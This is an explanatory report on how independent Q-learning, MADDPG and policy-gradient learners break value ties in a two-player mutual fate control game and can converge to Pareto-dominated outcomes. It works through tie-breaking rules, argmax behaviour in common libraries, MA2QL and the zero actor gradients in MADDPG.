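# Ties in Independent Q-Learning and MADDPG: How Self-Interested Learners Settle on Worse Outcomes in Cooperative Tasks

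## The claim and the two-player game behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs in one environment, where one program's actions can change another's reward. Typical cases are robots sharing a warehouse floor and self-driving cars sharing a road.

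Independent Q-learning (IQL) and multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) are well-known algorithms that can train each agent on its own reward. IQL gives every agent its own copy of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and each copy treats the other agents as part of the environment. MADDPG, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains each agent with a value estimator that takes in every agent's observations and actions and is used only during training. Researchers still use both. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies a form of IQL to optical chip design, and *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) uses MADDPG to train one agent that proposes mathematical statements alongside another that changes the data.

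Le and Ta (2024), in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that two self-interested learners can settle on an outcome that is worse for one or both of them and better for neither. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in 2025. Its argument about IQL and MADDPG is a single sentence that relies on a two-player game small enough to check by hand.

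### The game

Player 1 chooses a row and Player 2 chooses a column, at the same time. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff first and Player 2's second.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets 1 in the left column and 0 in the right, whichever row it chooses. Likewise, Player 2 gets 2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom, whichever column it chooses. Psychologists call this a mutual fate control game because each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. A is the generous action for both players, since it gives the partner the higher payoff without lowering the chooser's own.

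As an everyday example, suppose the entry buttons of two neighbouring flats are cross-wired, so that each opens only the other flat's street door. Pressing takes no effort, but a resident's own button never lets them in, so anyone who comes home without keys depends entirely on the neighbour. Both residents get in if both have the habit of pressing, but if neither does, both are stuck in the street and have saved no effort by not pressing.

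Le and Ta build a one-sided version of the same problem on a small grid map. One agent can reach its goal only if a second agent stands on a key square to open a door, and the second agent gains nothing from doing so.

### The terms, applied to the game

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, give the standard definitions of the game-theoretic terms that the argument needs.

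An agent is anything that makes decisions in the environment, and here the agents are the two players. A policy assigns a probability to each action an agent can take. Let *p* be the probability that Player 1 plays A, and *q* the probability that Player 2 plays A. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a joint policy.

The return is the total reward an agent collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), which extends MADDPG, writes each agent's goal as the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ sets how fast later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to a return of 10. In a game that the players play only once, the expected return is simply the expected reward. For the matrix above that gives

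- Player 1's expected return: U₁ = *q*
- Player 2's expected return: U₂ = 2*p*

Player 1 controls *p*, which does not appear in U₁, and player 2 controls *q*, which does not appear in U₂. Nearly everything below follows from these two facts.

The players in this game have individual rewards, meaning that each has its own reward function. Under a common reward, all agents receive the same number. If both players received the sum of the two payoffs, the four cells would give each of them 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each player's choice would then affect its own reward. Le and Ta use the word "cooperative" for settings with individual rewards too, even where those rewards may conflict. An agent that learns to maximise only its own expected return is an own-reward learner. Le and Ta also call such agents selfish, which is not a moral judgement, since the agent in the cross-wired flat is not trying to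 harm its neighbour.

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected return, given the other agents' policies. There is often just one, but in this game there are always infinitely many. For example, if Player 2 plays A with probability 0.7, Player 1's expected return is 0.7 whether it plays A, B, or any mixture of the two, so every policy is a best response for Player 1.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone does worse, and weak if some agent could change its policy without loss. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues give, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, two who both defect get −3 each, and a lone cooperator gets −5 while the defector gets 0.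 Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation falls from −3 to −5.

In the cross-wired game, by contrast, Player 1's expected return is *q* whatever its own probability *p*, and Player 2's is 2*p* whatever its own probability *q*. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so every joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, including random ones, as Le and Ta note. Neither can lose that way, so all these equilibria are weak. The best cell, (A, A), and the worst, (B, B), are both equilibria, and the equilibrium condition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

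One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome dominates it. Most games have several Pareto-optimal outcomes, because what one agent gains another loses. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a collision and each can stay on course or turn off. Albrecht and colleagues give the three outcomes without a crash payoffs of (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), none of which dominates another.

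In Le and Ta's game the players' interests never conflict. U₁ = *q* is highest when *q* = 1, U₂ = 2*p* is highest when *p* = 1, and both conditions can hold at once. If both players always play A, they get (1, 2), the highest possible payoff for each. Every other joint policy gives at least one player less and neither player more, so (A, A) is the only Pareto-optimal joint policy, even when the players may randomise.

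An outcome is *weakly* Pareto optimal if no other outcome is strictly better for every agent. This condition is weaker than Pareto optimality because an outcome can meet it even when one agent could gain at no cost to the others. The cell (A, B), which pays (0, 2), is weakly Pareto optimal because Player 2 already has its maximum of 2, even though Player 1 would do better at (A, A). The cell (B, A), which pays (1, 0), is also weakly Pareto optimal because Player 1 already has its maximum of 1. The cell (B, B) is not, because (A, A) pays (1, 2), which is strictly better than (0, 0) for both players.

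| Cell | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Which cells dominate it | Weakly Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1, 2 | weak | none | yes |
| (A, B) | 0, 2 | weak | (A, A) | yes |
| (B, A) | 1, 0 | weak | (A, A) | yes |
| (B, B) | 0, 0 | weak | all three others | no |

When players can randomize, a joint policy is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if at least one player always plays A.

Le and Ta remark that a weakly Pareto-optimal solution can be arbitrarily worse than a Pareto-optimal one. For example, if Player 2 received 2,000 instead of 2 when Player 1 plays A, the cell (B, A) would pay (1, 0) even though (1, 2,000) was available at no loss to Player 1. The cell would still be weakly Pareto optimal, because no outcome gives Player 1 more than 1.

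### What Le and Ta claim

Le and Ta start with policy-gradient methods, which change a policy in small steps in whatever direction raises the agent's return, but in this game no direction raises it. They then extend the point to algorithms that learn values, such as IQL and MADDPG. They argue that once the partner's policy is stable, an agent's learned values are the same for all of its actions. If the algorithm then breaks ties arbitrarily, the agents are prone to end up with a suboptimal joint policy.

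Suppose Player 2 has stopped learning and plays A seven times in ten. If Player 1 has estimated its values correctly, it gives both A and B a value of 0.7. A greedy algorithm, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, then has no basis in the rewards for choosing between them. The choice depends on some other feature of the program that is unrelated to Player 2's welfare.

The argument for an exact tie between Player 1's estimates for A and B assumes that Player 2 has settled. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines the common practice of treating other agents as part of the environment, so that each learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This is exact when the other agents are stationary but fails when they are learning too. While Player 2 is still learning, Player 1's reward drifts for reasons unrelated to its own actions, and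 its estimates for A and B can temporarily differ by chance.

Le and Ta's sentence does not state how often the players reach a bad result, and the matrix alone does not determine this. If each player broke its tie with one fair coin toss and kept to the result, all four cells would be equally likely, so the pair would reach (A, A) one time in four and a dominated cell three times in four. If the tie-breaking rule always chose A, they would reach (A, A) every time. The choice is "arbitrary" only in the sense that the agents' objectives do not determine it.

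Le and Ta conclude from this game that any multi-agent algorithm in which each agent optimises only its own objective is "susceptible to converging to Pareto Dominated policies." This means that such an algorithm can converge to a dominated policy, not that it will in every game. If an agent learning from its own reward can reach its goal without help and its actions affect nobody else, it has no such tie to break, and the matrix is no evidence that it will do badly. Le and Ta concede that the matrix may look contrived, but argue that the same structure appears in richer settings wherever one agent can help another and its own reward gives it no reason to.

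One example goes a long way toward showing that self-interested learners can settle on worse outcomes. Every joint policy in the matrix game maximises each agent's own objective, given what the other is doing, so an algorithm guided only by that objective has no basis for excluding the three bad cells. For agents like these, the objective alone therefore cannot guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. The matrix does not support the abstract's stronger conclusion that agents "have to act altruistically by considering the rewards of others" to achieve Pareto optimality. Two own-reward learners can reach (A, A) through lucky tie-breaking while ignoring each other's rewards, and a learning rule may have features beyond its objective that make the pair more or less likely to get there.

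The evidence for the two algorithms is also uneven. Le and Ta trained IQL and several policy-gradient methods on four grid maps, including the door map, but they did not run MADDPG. Their case against MADDPG depends entirely on the reasoning about stable partners and constant values.

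## Independent Q-learning: how the tie arises and how it is broken

Q-learning stores its estimate for each action as a single number, the Q-value. Training consists of playing the game over and over, and after each play the agent moves the Q-value of the action it took part of the way towards the reward it got. When a game has no later consequences, as in Le and Ta's matrix, the update is

Q(*a*) ← Q(*a*) + α(*r* − Q(*a*))

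Here *a* is the action taken, *r* is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If an action's Q-value is 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.55. The Q-values of the other actions do not change.

Most tasks also have states, such as a robot's position on a warehouse floor, and the agent then keeps a Q-value for every action in every state. If action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, the update is

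Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The new term is the discount factor γ times the agent's highest current Q-value for any action in the next state. The agent therefore learns from the reward it just received plus its own estimate of the best return that can follow. The matrix game has no next state, so the term disappears.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. The usual solution is ε-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise takes the greedy action. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the agent takes the other one 5% of the time.

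For a single learner in an unchanging environment, Albrecht and colleagues state that Q-values converge to the correct ones if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A rate of 1/*k* on the *k*th try of an action shrinks at such a pace, and in a game without states it makes the Q-value a plain average of the rewards that followed the action. A constant rate does not meet the condition, but programmers often use one because learning is otherwise slow.

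### One copy for each agent

In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues trace independent learning to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan and a 1998 paper by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier. In 2017 Ardi Tampuu and colleagues published a deep version, in which each agent's Q-values come from a neural network, and had two such agents play the video game Pong. The method is still a standard baseline, and Albrecht and colleagues note that independent learners can often compete with much more elaborate algorithms.

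The textbook's example shows that IQL can do well when agents are rewarded for helping. Two agents on an 11-by-11 grid must collect two items. Either agent can collect one of them alone, but both must stand beside the other and collect it at the same moment, which gives each a reward of one third. IQL learned this task faster than a central learner that chose actions for both agents, because each independent agent had 6 actions to try in each state, while the central learner had 36 pairs of actions. Both methods learned the best possible joint policy. An agent that didn't help collect the shared item would have missed out on its third, so its own reward was enough to teach it to cooperate.

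In Le and Ta's game, a player loses nothing by failing to help. An independent learner effectively learns from the reward for each of its actions averaged over the other agents' current policies, as Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write out in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*. If Player 2 plays A with a fixed probability *q*, Player 1's average reward is *q* for either action. On average, an update changes either Q-value by α(*q* − Q), which multiplies the expected gap between Q and *q* by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, 44 updates of an action remove 99% of the expected gap, whatever the starting value. Both of Player 1's Q-values therefore move toward *q*. If Player 1 plays A with a fixed probability *p*, both of Player 2's Q-values move toward 2*p* in the same way.

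The tie remains when the game is repeated forever with a discount factor γ. If Player 2 does not react to Player 1's earlier actions, each of Player 1's two Q-values must equal *q* plus γ times the larger of the two, so both equal *q*/(1 − γ). With *q* = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, both equal 7.

How exact the tie is depends on the learning rate. With the shrinking rate 1/*k* and a partner that always plays A, trying each action once sets both of Player 1's Q-values to exactly 1. With a constant rate and a partner that mixes its actions, the estimates keep fluctuating. At α = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, each fluctuates around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Player 1 tries the two actions in different rounds, so the estimates fluctuate separately, and the greedy action is whichever has the higher estimate at the time. The Q-values are also exactly tied before learning starts, because the textbook's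 version of IQL sets them all to zero.

For a single agent, it doesn't matter how a tie is broken. Albrecht and colleagues point out that when several actions share the highest correct value, an optimal policy can divide its probability among them in any way, since the agent's return is the same. With two agents, the choice still doesn't change the return of the agent making it, but the partner's return can depend entirely on that choice.

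### Rules for breaking the tie

In the textbook's pseudocode, the agent chooses one of the actions with the highest Q-value. The pseudocode does not specify which one, so the choice depends on the programmer or the programming language.

The simplest rule takes the tied action that comes first in the program's list, so the order of the list can determine whether the players reach the best or the worst outcome of the game. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and neither player explores. If the list runs A, B, both players choose A and receive 1 and 2, their Q-values for A rise above zero, and they keep playing A. If the list runs B, A, both choose B and receive nothing, so all the Q-values stay at zero and they keep playing B.

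*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured a similar effect in a single agent with several objectives. Among the optimal policies, an agent that broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered action clearly preferred Policy 0 to Policy 1, and an agent that favoured the higher-numbered action had the opposite preference. Both did better than an agent that broke ties at random. The low-index agent settled on a particular suboptimal policy in 1,493 fewer trials than the random one, almost 30% of all trials, and the high-index agent did so in 1,385 fewer. A fixed rule can therefore help when one agent has to act consistently over time, but it helps the partner in Le and Ta's game only if it happens to favour the generous action.

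A second rule picks at random among the tied actions. If each agent tosses a coin once after the values have tied, the four cells are equally likely and the expected total reward is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, against a maximum of 3.

Learning from scratch differs slightly because the first rewards can break the tie. For example, both players could start with Q-values of zero, toss a coin whenever those values are equal, and never explore.

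- If the first tosses give (A, A), both players are rewarded for A and stay there.
- If they give (B, B), nobody receives anything, nothing changes, and they toss again.
- If they give (A, B), Player 2 receives 2 for playing B and never leaves it. Player 1 receives 0, now and in every later round, and goes on tossing.
- If they give (B, A), Player 1 receives 1 for playing B and never leaves it, while Player 2 goes on tossing.

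With repeated tosses, there are three equally likely outcomes: the players finish at (A, A), Player 2 gets stuck on B, or Player 1 gets stuck on B. The average total reward per round is 3, 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the expected value is (3 + 1 + 0.5)/3, which is again 1.5.

A third rule keeps the current action unless another has a strictly higher value. Once the Q-values are equal, neither player switches, so every cell is absorbing and the pair stays in whichever cell it occupied when the tie began.

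| Rule, with no exploration | Where the pair ends up | Expected total reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list, A listed first | (A, A) | 3 |
| First in the list, B listed first | (B, B) | 0 |
| One coin toss each after the values tie | each cell with probability 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Keep the current action | the cell where the values tied | anything from 0 to 3 |

Some programs use Boltzmann exploration instead of simply choosing the action with the highest Q-value. It gives every action a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the probabilities follow the values. Garrido-Merchán presents a theorem, due to Karl Tuyls and colleagues, for a variant of Q-learning that updates all its values at once in very small steps at a constant temperature. Two terms then change an action's probability. One raises it if the action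 yields more reward than the agent's average, and the other pushes all the probabilities towards equality.

In the cross-wired game no action ever pays a player more than its average, so the first term is always zero. For Player 1 the equation reduces to

d*p*/d*t* = −*p*(1 − *p*)[log *p* − log(1 − *p*)]

This is positive when *p* is below a half and negative when it is above. Player 2's equation has the same form. At any temperature, both players end up playing A half the time, even if they start close to (A, A), unless a player starts with all its probability on one action. The expected total reward is again 1.5. The theorem is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the action taken.

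### More agents and more actions

Suppose *n* agents have *k* actions each, exactly one of which is generous. If every agent's own values are tied and each picks at random, the probability that all of them pick the generous action is *k*^(−*n*). This would be 1/4 for two agents with two actions each, 1/216 for three agents with six actions each (the numbers in one of the textbook's grid tasks), and 1/1,024 for ten agents with two actions each.

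These figures are the probability that all agents are generous at once, and they can overstate the loss. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's reward depends only on its left-hand neighbour. Each agent then receives its full reward with probability 1/*k*, so the expected total is 1/*k* of the maximum regardless of the number of agents. With two actions, that is half, as in Le and Ta's game. But if an agent's reward requires all the others to be generous, it gets a reward with probability *k*^(−(*n*−1)), and the loss grows quickly with the number of agents.

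### What code does with equal values

Programmers rarely write a tie-breaking rule themselves. They call a library function, usually named argmax, that returns the position of the largest number in a list. When several numbers tie for largest, the argmax functions in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, and in the neural-network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow return the first of the tied positions. The Data APIs standard, a common standard for such libraries, requires the same behavior. However, the documentation for TensorFlow's older version of the function doesn't guarantee which position it returns.

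An IQL program that calls one of these functions on exactly equal values will therefore normally apply the first-in-the-list rule, even if its author never thought about ties. This behavior can change with the software version. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a PyTorch 1.6 user reported that a list of four zeros gave the last position instead of the first, and another user recalled that version 1.7 had corrected this. With all values at zero, that difference alone would have switched two players in the cross-wired game from (A, A) to (B, B).

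Gymnasium's *Frozenlake benchmark*, a Q-learning tutorial, deliberately breaks ties by picking at random among the actions with the highest value. An earlier version of the Gymnasium tutorial attempted the same thing, with a comment warning that argmax "would always take the first one", but its test for equality contains a mistake. The code checks whether all the values are non-zero, then compares the resulting true or false with the first value. As a result, the agent picks at random when two actions both have a value of 0, but takes the first action when both have a value of 0.7. In Le and Ta's game, an agent running that code would break ties differently depending on how generous its partner had been.

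Deep versions of IQL seldom produce exactly equal values, because a neural network starts from random weights and its outputs for two equivalent actions will differ slightly. The greedy choice is then the action with the larger output. Because the reward favours neither action, this choice depends on the starting weights and the order of the training data, and can differ between runs.

### What one exploratory move does

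Exploration disturbs the tie even after both players have settled. Suppose α = 0.1, ties go to A, and both players are at (A, A) with correct estimates, so Player 1 has a Q-value of 1 for both actions and Player 2 has a Q-value of 2 for both. In the first round, Player 2 explores and plays B.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's values for A, B | Player 2's values for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
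| Start | | | | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1 | A | B (exploring) | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | B | A | 1, 0 | 0.9, 1 | 1.8, 2 |
| 3 | B | B | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| 4 | A | A | 1, 2 | 0.91, 0.9 | 1.82, 1.8 |

Player 1 did nothing wrong in the first round, but its estimate for A falls to 0.9 because it played A when Player 2 stopped helping. B now looks better, so Player 1 switches to B, and Player 2 loses its reward in the second round. Player 2 then switches too. By the fourth round, both players are back to A. This pattern resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a rule discussed later in this report. The recovery depends on the tie being broken in favor of A in the fourth round and on neither player exploring before then.

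The same kind of move has the opposite effect at (B, B) when all the Q-values are zero. If Player 2 explores and plays A while Player 1 plays B, Player 1 receives 1 and raises its estimate for B to 0.1, while its estimate for A stays at 0. In the two-flats example, a resident who did not press the button finds the street door open and learns that not pressing works. Player 2 receives nothing, so its estimate for A stays at 0 and it has no reason to repeat the move. If the pair then returns to (B, B), Player 1's estimate for B decays to 0.09, 0.081 and so on but never reaches zero, so B stays ahead of A.

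The players leave (B, B) together only if both explore A in the same round. Starting from zero, this raises Player 1's estimate for A to 0.1 and Player 2's to 0.2, and both switch. With ε = 0.1 and B as the greedy action for both, they explore A together with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 rounds. Exactly one of them plays A with probability 0.095, or about once in 11 rounds, and this strengthens the other's preference for B. Optimistic variants of Q-learning, which lower an estimate more slowly than they raise it, would reduce the disturbance at (A, A) but would also make the false credit for B last longer.

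These are single steps from chosen starting points, so they do not determine what share of its time a pair would spend in each cell. That share depends on α, ε, how fast each shrinks, and the tie-breaking rule.

### Taking turns to learn

The problem in the last table arises partly because both players learn at once, which researchers call the non-stationarity problem. Su and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, IQL has no theoretical guarantee of convergence for this reason. In their remedy, multi-agent alternate Q-learning (MA2QL), the agents take turns updating their Q-values while the others keep their policies fixed. Changing IQL to MA2QL only requires swapping two lines of code.

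Su and colleagues prove that if each agent learns its Q-values accurately enough during its turn, the joint policy converges to a Nash equilibrium. They also found that MA2QL consistently outperformed IQL on simulated particles, simulated robots and StarCraft battles. All agents in their setting share one reward, so the experiments do not show what happens when an action affects only another agent's reward. Their neural-network version also departs from the proof's assumptions, because it learns partly from experience stored when the other agents had earlier policies.

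In the cross-wired game, MA2QL makes the tie cleaner but does not resolve it. If Player 1 goes first, with Player 2 fixed at some *q*, Player 1 learns that both its actions are worth *q* and breaks the tie by whatever rule the program uses. Player 2 then learns that both its actions are worth 2*p* and does the same. The players face the same ties in the second round. If the rule is to keep the current action, they never leave their starting actions. If the rule is to choose the first action in the list, they reach (A, A) or (B, B) after one turn each, depending on which action is listed first. MA2QL's guarantee of a Nash equilibrium does not help here, because every joint policy in this game is one.

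The proof does not strictly apply to this game, because it assumes a shared reward and a single best action for every agent in every state. It also requires each agent's estimates to be accurate to within Δ/6, where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the alternatives, so that the remaining errors cannot change which action ranks highest. In Le and Ta's game Δ is zero, so even exact estimates cannot single out an action. If both players received the sum of the two payoffs, A would be worth 2 more than B to Player 1 and 1 more to Player 2, whatever the other player did. Δ would then be 1, estimates accurate to within 1/6 would suffice, and the pair would reach (A, A) after one turn each.

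Su and colleagues acknowledge that the single-best-action assumption may fail, and they suggest adding small random noise to the reward function so that no two actions are exactly equal. Noise of at most δ reduces the return by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 0.1 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. This bound applies to every agent when all agents share a reward, but when each has its own, it applies only to the agent whose choice the noise decides. Suppose a program draws the noise once for each action and Player 1's draw favours B. If Player 1 follows it, Player 1 loses almost nothing but Player 2 loses its entire reward. With an independent draw for each player, the chance that the noise favours A for both is again one in four.

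## MADDPG and policy-gradient learners: why the gradient is zero

MADDPG copes with changing partners by recording every agent's action, rather than by making the agents take turns as MA2QL does. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that if the learner knows all the agents' actions, what happens next no longer depends on the policies that produced them, so the learning problem stays fixed while everyone learns.

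*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that MADDPG is no longer widely used but that researchers have extensively adopted its ideas, including the centralised critic. MADDPG's behaviour at a tie therefore matters for its successors too.

### How MADDPG trains its agents

Each agent has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy, which turns the agent's own observation into an action. The critic estimates that agent's return from all agents' observations and actions. Agents that share one reward can share a critic, but agents with individual rewards each need their own.

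The basic version of MADDPG is for continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Its actor outputs one action instead of a list of probabilities. Training repeats five steps.

1. Each agent takes the action its actor outputs, plus some random noise for exploration.
2. The program stores the observations, the actions and every agent's reward in a replay buffer, which in Lowe and colleagues' experiments holds a million entries.
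3. For agent *i*, the program draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target for each one: *y* = *r*ᵢ + γQᵢ′(**x**′, *a*₁′, …, *a*ₙ′). Here *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own reward, **x**′ is the next set of observations, and *a*₁′ to *a*ₙ′ are the actions the actors would take there. Qᵢ′ is a slow-moving copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.
4. The program adjusts agent *i*'s critic to reduce the squared difference between Qᵢ and *y*.
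5. It adjusts agent *i*'s actor in the direction that raises Qᵢ.

With μᵢ for the actor and θᵢ for its parameters, the direction in step 5 is the average over the batch of

∇θᵢ μᵢ(*o*ᵢ) · ∇*a*ᵢ Qᵢ(**x**, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ, …, *a*ₙ), with *a*ᵢ = μᵢ(*o*ᵢ)

The second factor is the critic's slope in the agent's own action, or how much the estimated return would rise if the agent changed its action slightly and the other agents' recorded actions stayed the same. The first factor converts that change of action into a change of parameters. If the slope is zero, the product is zero and the actor's parameters do not change.

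Le and Ta group MADDPG with IQL as a value-based algorithm, while CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* documentation classes it as an actor-critic method. MADDPG is value-based only in that its actors follow the gradient of a learned Q-function. Training never compares the values of separate actions to pick the highest, so there is no argmax to break a tie.

### The two critics in Le and Ta's game

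Let *a*₁ be a number between 0 and 1, the weight Player 1 puts on A, and let *a*₂ be the same for Player 2. If a weight counts as a probability, the exact critics are

- Q₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *a*₂
- Q₂(*a*₁, *a*₂) = 2*a*₁

The slopes of Q₁ in *a*₁ and Q₂ in *a*₂ are zero everywhere, so neither actor moves from its starting point. If the random starting weights give *a*₁ = 0.3 and *a*₂ = 0.6, each player earns 0.6 per round throughout training, although players 1 and 2 could have earned 1 and 2 respectively.

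Le and Ta's argument assumes that the partner's policy is stable, but that assumption is unnecessary for MADDPG here because Q₁ = *a*₂ is correct even while Player 2 is still learning. An IQL agent can credit its own action with a reward that its partner caused. In MADDPG, Player 1's critic takes Player 2's action as an input, so an accurate critic attributes the reward to that action alone.

As with IQL, repeating the game changes nothing if Player 2 does not react to Player 1's earlier actions.

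Player 2's critic does have a slope in *a*₁. Since Q₂ = 2*a*₁, raising *a*₁ by 0.1 raises Player 2's return by 0.2. Player 2's critic and the rewards in the buffer therefore both contain, throughout training, the information that would lead Player 1 to the generous action. But step 3 uses only the agent's own reward, and step 5 uses only its own critic. In a public implementation, PaddlePaddle's *Source code for parl.algorithms.paddle.maddpg* (2022), the function that updates an actor also evaluates only that agent's critic. A later section covers remedies, including training an actor on its partner's critic.

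### Discrete actions

The players in the matrix choose between two discrete actions, so a function of their actions has no slope. Lowe and colleagues handle discrete choices with Gumbel-Softmax. The actor outputs a score for each action. The program adds random noise to the scores and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. A temperature setting controls how close the weights come to an all-or-nothing choice. The weights are random, but they change smoothly with the scores, so the program can compute a slope. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the resulting actor update as the average of ∇*a* Q · ∇θ *a*, the same two factors as before.

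The smoothing introduces a bias because the slope is that of the smoothed problem, not the original one. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested whether this bias explains MADDPG's poor results in grid worlds. They replaced the original estimator, which uses a temperature of 1, with four alternatives on nine cooperative tasks. The best alternative made little difference on the simplest tasks, but on a warehouse task with four robots it raised the maximum return from 2.68 to 4.16, a 55% increase.

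No estimator of this kind helps in Le and Ta's game. They all estimate how a change in the scores would change the critic's output, but Player 1's exact critic gives the same output for any weights on A and B, so a bias in the second step of the calculation cannot produce a useful gradient. The noise still makes an actor with two equal scores choose A and B about half the time each, even though its parameters never change.

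### What moves the actor in practice

In practice, the critic is a neural network that starts from random weights, so at first its output does vary with the agent's own action. The actor follows this false gradient until the critic becomes accurate, then stops at whatever policy it has reached. The direction it moves depends on the critic's starting weights and the first batches of data, just as the outcome in IQL depends on the tie-breaking rule.

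A critic can also have the wrong slope even if it gives the right value for all four cells. CleanMARL recommends all-or-nothing actions for collecting experience and training the critic, but smoothed actions for training the actor. The actor's update then depends on the critic's slope at mixtures of A and B, where the critic has no training data, so the slope need not be zero.

Some programs add a penalty to the actor's loss that is not in Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm. The code for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Effective Coverage Control with Connectivity Constraints*, which builds on OpenAI's MADDPG program, adds 0.001 times the mean squared score. PaddlePaddle's version adds the same term. This penalty normally just keeps the scores from growing too large. When the critic's slope is zero, only the penalty still changes the scores, and it pulls both to zero, which means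 playing A and B equally often.

This pull is not slow despite its small coefficient, because both programs use the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny unopposed gradient still produces steps of ordinary size.

Uniform play gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 0.5 and Player 2 one of 1, the same as when two IQL agents each choose an action by coin toss.

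A small critic error can outweigh the penalty, though. Suppose Player 1's critic persistently values A 0.009 above B, and its output changes linearly between the two. At a temperature of 1, the error balances the penalty when A's score is 2 above B's, and A then has the larger weight in 88% of samples. An error of less than 1% of Player 1's reward range is therefore enough to determine which action it favours. An error of the same size in the opposite direction would make it favour B just as strongly.

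Ties can also affect evaluation after training. In many evaluations, the noise is switched off and the actor takes the action with the highest score. If the penalty has shrunk the two scores to, say, 0.0002 and 0.0001, an actor that played almost uniformly in training will always play A in evaluation. Two such players can land in any of the four cells, so the evaluation total may be 0 or 3 for policies that earned 1.5 on average during training.

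These conclusions come from the equations and the code, not from measurements. None of the work discussed here, including the papers by Lowe and colleagues and by Tilbury and colleagues, tested MADDPG on a game in which an agent's action changes only its partner's reward. How far critic errors push the actors in practice is therefore an open question.

One of Lowe and colleagues' tasks comes close to such a game. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the right one but cannot move, and a listener can move but does not know which landmark to go to. With MADDPG, the listener reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time, while several methods without a centralised critic failed to learn the task. However, the speaker in this task loses reward when the listener goes the wrong way. If only the listener were rewarded, the speaker's message would affect only the listener's return. The speaker's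 exact critic would then give every message the same value, so its actor would get no gradient towards naming the right landmark.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. They make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average. Le and Ta derive the result for these methods from the standard formula

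∇*J*ᵢ = Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ Aᵢ(*s*, *a*) ∇πᵢ(*a* | *s*)

where *J*ᵢ is agent *i*'s expected return, *d*(*s*) is a weight for how often state *s* occurs, Aᵢ is the advantage and πᵢ is the policy. If the agent's action doesn't affect its reward, Aᵢ is the same for every action and can move outside the inner sum. What remains inside is Σₐ ∇πᵢ(*a* | *s*), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

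If Player 1 raises its probability of A by 0.01, it lowers its probability of B by 0.01. Both actions earn *q* on average, so the 0.01*q* it gains from A cancels the 0.01*q* it loses from B.

Albrecht and colleagues give the equations for two players who each have two actions and climb their own expected reward in very small steps. If *r*₁₁, *r*₁₂, *r*₂₁ and *r*₂₂ are Player 1's payoffs by row and column, its probability of A changes at a rate proportional to

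*q*(*r*₁₁ − *r*₁₂ − *r*₂₁ + *r*₂₂) + (*r*₁₂ − *r*₂₂)

In this game, that is *q*(1 − 0 − 1 + 0) + (0 − 0), which is zero for every *q*. Player 2's equation gives zero in the same way.

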